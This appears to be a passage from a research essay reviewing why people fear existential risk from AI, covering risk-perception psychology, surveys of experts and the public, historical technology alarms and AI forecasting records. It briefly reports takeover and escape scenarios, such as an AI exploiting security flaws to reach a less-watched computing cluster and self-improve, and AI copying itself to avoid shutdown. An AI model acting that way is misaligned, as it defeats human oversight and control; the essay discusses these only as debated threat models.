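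From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed a more precise account of how unfamiliarity affects fear. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. The ratings fell into two main groups, "dread" and "unknown" risk. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Hazards high in unknown risk are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Experts' judgments of risk roughly followed expected annual deaths, whereas laypeople's also followed these qualities, especially dread. Two of Slovic's lay groups ranked nuclear power riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it 20th.

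Strong AI would presumably score high on both. The public may have overrated the danger of nuclear power, but that is weak evidence that it overrates the danger of AI. Dread depends partly on a technology's potential to kill a great many people at once, and the two sides dispute whether AI has that potential. Counting yearly deaths, as the experts do, works for cars and X-rays but is of little use here, because an extinction would happen only once and the count would be zero until then.

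*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applies Slovic's ideas to AI indirectly. The researchers took a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted the respondents into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29.1% of respondents. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk drivers. Rafe and colleagues infer that people apply a general outlook on danger to many different hazards.

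That would lend some support to the view that fear of AI comes from the person rather than the machine. But the study compares types of people, not types of hazard as Slovic did, so it cannot show whether dread or unfamiliarity makes AI frightening. Novelty is a poor explanation for the link, because few hazards are more familiar than traffic. Some respondents may pick the strongest answer on any scale. A general alertness to danger is not a defect, either. People are right to call speeding a serious problem, given that about 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025.

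### Intolerance of uncertainty

Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, tested whether intolerance of uncertainty is associated with fear of AI. In July 2023 they surveyed 1,849 Arabic speakers in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Participants rated their fear of four things, including "robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". They also rated how well 12 statements described them, such as "I find it stressful not knowing what will happen in the future."

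The 12 statements measure two sides of the trait. Prospective anxiety, the urge to prepare for possible dangers by finding out what will happen, had a correlation of 0.24 with fear of AI. Inhibitory anxiety, the tendency to freeze when things are unclear, had a correlation of 0.20. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the differences in fear that each side can account for, which is about 6% for prospective anxiety and 4% for inhibitory anxiety. These shares can't be added together because the two sides overlap a good deal.

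A correlation of 0.24 is real but modest. If we split people at the median on both intolerance of uncertainty and fear of AI, and the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 58% of the more intolerant half would also be in the more fearful half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Many people are afraid of AI even though they cope well with uncertainty, and many others cope badly with it but don't fear AI.

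The study cannot show that the trait causes the fear, because Kerbage and colleagues measured both at the same time. Dread of AI might make someone more anxious about the future, or something else, such as living in an unstable country or having an anxious temperament, might raise both. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also tested whether a person's sense of control over life affects fear of AI through intolerance of uncertainty, and found only very small indirect links. One part of the questionnaire they used for this test had a reliability score of 0.45, below the 0.7 researchers usually want, so its results are weak evidence.

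The sample limits the result further. The team sent a link to an initial group and asked them to pass it on to people they knew. Participants' average age was 21, and nearly three-quarters were women. Such a sample can show that a relation exists, but the relation may be much stronger or weaker among, say, middle-aged American voters. The fear scale also did not measure how likely participants thought a catastrophe was or whether they thought anyone should stop building AI, so the study concerns fear rather than opposition.

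Jo's review is similarly cautious. It says that catastrophic fears about AI "may be reinforced" by a low tolerance of uncertainty, but that evidence about causes is limited and doctors have to tell valid concerns from pathological ones. Jo lists media stories, imagined scenarios and warnings from prominent experts among the things that can strengthen such fears. These are very different routes to a belief, and someone who becomes afraid after hearing Geoffrey Hinton may well pass the test of formation.

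### Moral conviction

The most direct evidence that opponents of AI feel first and reason afterwards comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. For part of the study, they analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to the team's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, headlines treated AI as a moral matter even more than vaccines or genetically modified food. This moral framing rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

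Headlines show how editors write about AI, which may not match how its opponents think. People who object to something in moral terms can also have good reasons, as they do with drunk driving, which kills people.

The researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about four uses of AI: art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose using AI. Most opponents said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity and treat it as a sign of moral conviction. This was true of most opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools, but not of most opponents of chatbots.

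A statistical model of the answers suggested that one underlying attitude explained people's views of all four uses better than separate concerns about each. People who objected to AI art, for example, were also more likely to object to AI lawyers. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people react morally first and find reasons later. They write in their summary that "you're probably not watching someone think" when a person gives three reasons against AI and each fails under mild scrutiny.

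The model does not establish that order, though. It shows that the attitudes go together, which would also happen if one general reason had led people to one general conclusion. Someone who trusts no AI company, or who believes these companies took artists' work without permission, has a reason to oppose every product they sell. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies.

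The team also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation (roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile) used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. The researchers had measured some of these attitudes up to 573 days before the behaviour, which is good evidence that the convictions are sincere and lasting rather than excuses for not using AI. Vegetarians also give up meals that other people would enjoy, so forgoing a benefit does not show that the convictions are mistaken.

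The biggest limitation of the moralisation research for the dispute about strong AI is its choice of subject. The surveys covered art, chatbots, legal tools and companions, but not whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the objections may differ in kind. Someone who finds an AI companion degrading may not care whether its users are happier, while someone who opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone would lose that reason if the danger disappeared. The ban that the Future of Life Institute demands is conditional, so people who hold to its terms are by definition sensitive to consequences. Some of them might still find a new objection if the conditions were met. Researchers could test this with a survey, but the existing studies do not settle it.

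Consequence insensitivity is also not necessarily irrational. Most people would oppose slavery even if an economist proved that it raised output, and few would call that irrational. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given the facts about AI and how moralisation works. Someone might object to superintelligence, for example, because they believe no company may gamble with the lives of billions of people without their agreement, however good the odds. That person rejects the comparison of (*p* − *q*) × *L* with *C* rather than miscalculating it. The weakness of this view is that delay also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them, such as patients with incurable diseases.

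The researchers' own opinions deserve the same scrutiny as their subjects'. Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's doctoral supervisor, says in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) that smart people "lose their minds" when someone praises a technology that is, despite the hype and doom, "normal technology". Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI is normal technology, and no survey of AI's opponents can settle that.

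### Errors in the other direction

People may be too trusting of AI as well as too fearful, though psychological research tends to look for the causes of fear. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people assume that a smarter machine is a more moral one. They preregistered all nine, publishing their plans in advance so that they could not quietly change the analysis to get a striking result. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct, a machine's intelligence is no reason to trust its motives.

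In the typical experiment, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Experts had found that the character had very low intelligence, but then a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) or a pill (for Tom) suddenly raised it to a superhuman level. Participants rated the character before and after the change on scales from 1 to 7.

To rule out a misunderstanding, some of the studies defined "intelligence" for participants as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Myers and Everett also separated moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence is knowing what people consider right and predicting the effects of one's actions. Moral motivation is wanting to help, to be fair and to avoid harm. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to have greater moral competence, but its skill at achieving goals is no reason to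 expect it to have stronger moral motivation.

Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more moral as they became more intelligent. In one study, the boost in intelligence raised Tom's rating for moral motivation by about 0.8 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.75. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom barely changed. OmegaAI's low starting point may exaggerate these effects, since a very stupid AI hardly seems to have motives. But in two pilot studies the AI began at the level of current models, and participants still judged it more moral once it became smarter.

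This result counts against Edward Clint's theory that we evolved to be alarmed by signs of a more capable mind. If he were right, people should trust a superhuman OmegaAI less. The danger ratings fit the theory somewhat better, but they varied between studies. In the last study, participants were asked directly what the boost would change, and they expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Other studies found that the boost had no effect on perceived danger or slightly reduced it. Myers and Everett suggest that greater intelligence makes an AI seem more able to do harm but less inclined to, and that these impressions partly cancel out.

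The assumption has some support in research, cited by Myers and Everett, showing that more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better. Myers and Everett attribute this mostly to the safety training that companies add, and warn that a model without it would not behave the same way. If they are right, people who trust clever machines have a belief that roughly fits today's evidence, but they formed it for a bad reason, and it could become false without warning if a company cut back on safety work. The public might also see less need to demand that work.

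The participants in these studies were British, recruited online, and reacting to a few paragraphs about an imaginary machine, so their answers may not predict how they would treat a real one. But the studies do show that not all of people's instincts about AI make them fearful, so correcting for psychological bias would not necessarily make the public less worried.

### Does the fear follow the danger?

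Studies of personality explain why one person is more afraid than another, but not why both are as afraid as they are. In a village below a volcano, nervous residents will be more frightened than calm ones whether or not it is about to erupt, so it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude from that difference that the volcano is safe.

Opinion polls can at least show whether fear changes with events, and the evidence on this is mixed. Quinnipiac's September poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, but concern has not risen evenly across political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov polls people who have signed up to its panel, a kind of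 sample Roser excluded, but this matters less for a trend than for a single figure.

Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI progress, so that progress alone cannot explain why only one group became more worried. An inherited fear of strange minds cannot explain it either, because both groups would share it. The divide has also reversed. Rafe and colleagues cite earlier research that found conservatives more apprehensive, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026.

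One plausible reason is that people take cues from their party. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, and voters may have sided with or against him. If Americans' views on the risk of extinction from AI depend partly on their politics, the number of worried people is weak evidence about the danger, whether that number is rising or falling.

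## Why informed people disagree

AI experts disagree about AI even more sharply than the public does. Party loyalty may explain some of the public's disagreement, but it is a poor explanation for the experts'. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

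If fear were driving the worried side, its arguments should be less substantial than its opponents', or should appeal more to values and less to facts and causes.

### What the two sides contradict each other about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which guests usually talk for two to three hours. They collected nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 and used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks of AI. The models then broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them, adding unstated premises that the argument needed. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their results and produced the final version.

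Koçak and colleagues compiled 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks. Of the 209 about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and had models judge whether one person could hold both. The models judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs incompatible. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships, where the two sides were more often talking about different things.

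The models then identified the clashing premises in each conflicting pair. They labeled a clash a "root" if settling another would not also settle it. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns of figures below would match.

| Kind of premise | What it states | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
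| Forecast | What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk are about causes and forecasts, and only about one in nine is about values. The method can detect disputes about values. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion, says it relieves loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements, but he thinks real human company is better.

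The pessimists also gave at least as much reasoning as the optimists. Across all the AI topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. Within a topic, both sides used a similar mix of kinds of premises. The difference is small, and a longer argument isn't necessarily better. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to explain themselves more fully.

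### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues use LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared on the podcast separately, as their main example. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. Developers will build a system as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and then work upwards, much as engineers refined turbojets over decades until they were safe. He also expects many organisations to have AI, so good systems can be used against rogue ones. He says new technologies have always led people to develop countermeasures, and concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable.

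Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. Mathematical checks on a program can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the program rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. People can recover from a mistake in ordinary computer security, but not from an existential catastrophe.

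The models found seven clashes between the two men, and traced them to three roots:

- Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can good AIs stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent?
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about a disaster from which nobody could recover?

The comparison probably understates the role of values, even though both men regard extinction as unacceptable and research could help with all three questions. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. Both could be true. People fly even though nobody can guarantee that an aeroplane won't crash. Getting from "no guarantee" to "do not build it" also requires a value judgement about how much risk of extinction is acceptable. The models classified these two conclusions as contradictory, so the 82%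 figure may be somewhat too high.

Another pair, the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagrees about what counts as evidence. Andreessen calls arguments for existential risk unfalsifiable, more like religion than science. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches a less closely watched computing cluster, and improves itself there. The models labelled their dispute over whether such arguments are testable as "factual". Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason to believe something.

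Humans also checked only part of the results. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not review the later steps, in which the models identified the root clashes and classified them by type.

The reasons people state may not be the ones that moved them. A professor frightened by a film can construct a detailed argument for his belief, and so can an investor whose belief came from owning shares. Podcast guests are also a selected group, since someone whose only objection to AI was a bad feeling would be unlikely to get a three-hour interview. The study is good evidence that an articulate case for worry exists and resembles the case against it, but it cannot rule out that the fear came before the arguments.

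### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, sharing what they know might bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

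The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The other two sceptics and all 11 concerned participants were experts on AI risk or related subjects. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

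At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', and many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. Short-term expectations do not explain much of it either. Participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and estimated how far each answer would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about 5%. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid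 being shut down. Sceptics tended to be unmoved by theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Near-term economic effects, often raised in this debate, mattered little to either group.

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. Both put the chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow:

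- how long AI would then take to get far ahead of people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups were closer on what would happen over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. These estimates are close partly because the question covered a wider range of harms. But the sceptics were not assuming that AI is harmless, and many of them found even their own low estimates of existential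 risk worrying. Someone who expects the danger in 2450 has much less reason to support a pause today.

The two groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

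A commenter on the institute's summary explains that willingness by arguing that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because the past contains no example of it. Without this explanation, the willingness might look like a weakness for elaborate stories. Another commenter replies that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign. Both commenters seem right. The first explains why worried people argue as they do, but that doesn't make their arguments more reliable.

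For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests a social influence on both sides. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can keep its opinion long after the evidence has changed.

### What AI researchers estimate

The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so the collaboration cannot show how common either view is. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known survey on that question, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to almost everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. They randomly assigned people different versions of the extinction question to test the effect of wording. The three versions below asked about "human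 extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What might cause it | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent as a group. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves.

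Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell nearly a million-fold when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

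The answers also vary widely around the medians. Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the general version of the question ran from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably echo published surveys and other human writing, so anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

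An even larger survey seems at first to conflict with these results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their colleague Karanam answers, "our survey suggests not". When asked "What worries you most about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

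The two surveys are compatible, however. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, too, 86% said that misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. An open question shows what comes to mind first, and a request for a probability shows what people say once someone has raised the possibility, but neither measures how carefully they have thought about it.

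A person's estimate of the risk also does not determine what they want done. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 39% a faster one, and 27% the current one. Values matter more here than in the podcast arguments, which were mainly about the size of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* reports a survey that asked respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe killing at least ten million people was and how much risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

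### Self-selection on both sides

Sceptics suspect these surveys attract worried people. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares polling AI safety researchers about AI risk to polling philosophers of religion about God. Most philosophers of religion are believers, but that doesn't mean most philosophers are. The commenter suspects a milder form of the same problem in the surveys by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also questions the 2023 results.

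Self-selection can affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the general extinction question from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

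In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace answers the charge against the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents had no strong interest in the subject that might have drawn them to the survey.

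Grace is defending her own work, but this is a good answer to the claim that activists produced the median. The other figures could still be biased. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share holding that view would be about 31% rather than 47%. That is much lower, but it is not a fringe view. The survey of 4,000 researchers is more exposed to such bias because its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts.

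But if people who have barely considered the question also say 5%, that number may reflect a vague sense that disaster is possible more than expertise. Researchers who had thought about the question more gave somewhat higher estimates. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

Field's survey raises the same difficulty about the sceptics. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 took part. Their opinions formed two clusters. In one, AI was a tool that people can control and switch off, and in the other it was an agent that might develop drives of its own. Many respondents knew little about the arguments for danger. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the premise about gaining resources and resisting shutdown. The least concerned respondents knew least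 about such ideas, and Field suggests that this unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism.

On that account, the sceptics are the ones who don't know the subject, which reverses the usual charge of "fear of the unknown". But the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The scepticism may also come first, since people who think an idea is silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. When Field gave participants a short reading about AI safety, their views barely changed. The superforecasters are stronger evidence against the account, since they studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and remained sceptical.

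Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with technical ideas in machine learning. The sample included only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study.

The adversarial collaboration had a similar weakness. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk. The superforecasters were selected for their success at forecasting events that resolve much sooner than 2100. In an earlier and larger tournament, cited by Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%. This gap is wide but far narrower than the one between the collaboration's two groups of 11.

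Selection also happens before anyone sends out a survey. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to join the small field that studies the danger, and people who expect it to do great good are more likely to build it. Surveys of safety researchers therefore probably overstate the concern among informed people. Surveys of AI researchers in general may understate it, since they leave out people who avoided or left the field because it seemed too dangerous.

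## The record of warnings, forecasts and AI systems

The results of expert surveys depend on who responds, so it helps to look at what has happened. People have raised alarms about new technologies before, many forecasts about AI can now be checked, and AI companies have disclosed cases in which their systems did things nobody wanted.

### Past alarms about technology

The alarm over recombinant DNA proved exaggerated. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment where the risk seemed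 greater. No epidemic followed, even after governments relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s bacteria were producing human insulin for people with diabetes. The scientists who raised the alarm understood the technique as well as anyone, and their mistake did little harm because the voluntary halt lasted less than a year.

The warnings about leaded petrol were right, and the authorities set them aside for half a century. American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. The next year five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public too. The companies answered that nobody had shown this harm. The US Surgeon General's committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales continued. In the 1970s researchers linked even low levels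 of lead to lower intelligence in children. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Opposition to nuclear power, the hazard that Slovic's lay groups ranked riskiest, has a mixed record. Opponents predicted serious accidents, and these happened at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. But air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so opposition to reactors probably increased deaths where it kept coal plants running.

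Unfamiliarity was a poor guide to harm in these cases. Gene splicing was the least familiar of the three technologies and did the least harm, while lead, which doctors had known to be poisonous for centuries, did the most. How often past alarms came true also depends on which ones a writer picks, so these three examples are no basis for estimating how likely alarms about AI are to come true.

A deeper problem with using such a list to judge the risk of extinction is that a technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to add it to the list. Suppose ten past technologies had each carried a 5% chance of human extinction. Humanity would have had a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would have counted ten false alarms out of ten, just as they would have if the technologies had been perfectly safe. Philosophers disagree about whether our own survival is evidence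 of safety in a case like this. Even if it is, surviving all ten would be only about 1.7 times as likely if the technologies were perfectly safe as if each carried a 5% risk.

During the Second World War, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which nobody could test without risking everyone's life. His colleagues calculated that it would not happen, and the first atomic test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954, however, American bomb designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would add almost nothing to the blast. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the mistake did not cause a global catastrophe, so the designers could correct it.

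A long run of failed doomsday predictions is only weak evidence against a new one, because nobody would be left to record an extinction prediction that came true. Those failures don't support the new prediction either, so someone who predicts extinction still needs an argument. Smaller failures and shorter-term forecasts are more informative because people are still around to check them.

### Forecasts of AI progress

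In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They competed in teams, with prizes for accuracy, and tried to persuade one another. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would make the two groups' forecasts converge, but they did not. The median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

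By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
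| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the error. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

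Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The sceptics' preferred precedent, that the world usually changes slowly, therefore helped their forecasts on most subjects but hurt them on AI.

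Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

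Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

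Todd gives two reasons for his errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace did not last. He also had not fully grasped that on a steady exponential trend, a benchmark score can rise from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%.

Some forecasts were too fast, though, including several of the most famous. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026, five had come due and four of those had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a leap to superintelligence in 2027, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland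 and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

These results are compatible with Todd's. Todd looked mainly at panels of forecasters and at benchmarks, while a collection of prominent predictions will contain a disproportionate number of extreme ones. Even *AI 2027* underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic output by then.

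Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the institute's regular panel in summer 2025 and spring 2026. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters thought AI in 2040 would most likely rank as a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group chose "technology of the century", like electricity. Their median date for strong AI, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

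### Why speed does not settle danger

In the tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. If good short-term forecasters had been consistently more worried than the others, or less, their views on extinction would deserve extra weight. The result gives little reason to think that people who misjudged the speed of AI must also have misjudged its danger.

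Many of the 38 questions in that test were about other subjects, such as energy and nuclear weapons, so it could have missed a link between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk. The experts were both less wrong about AI progress and more worried about extinction, but this compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways.

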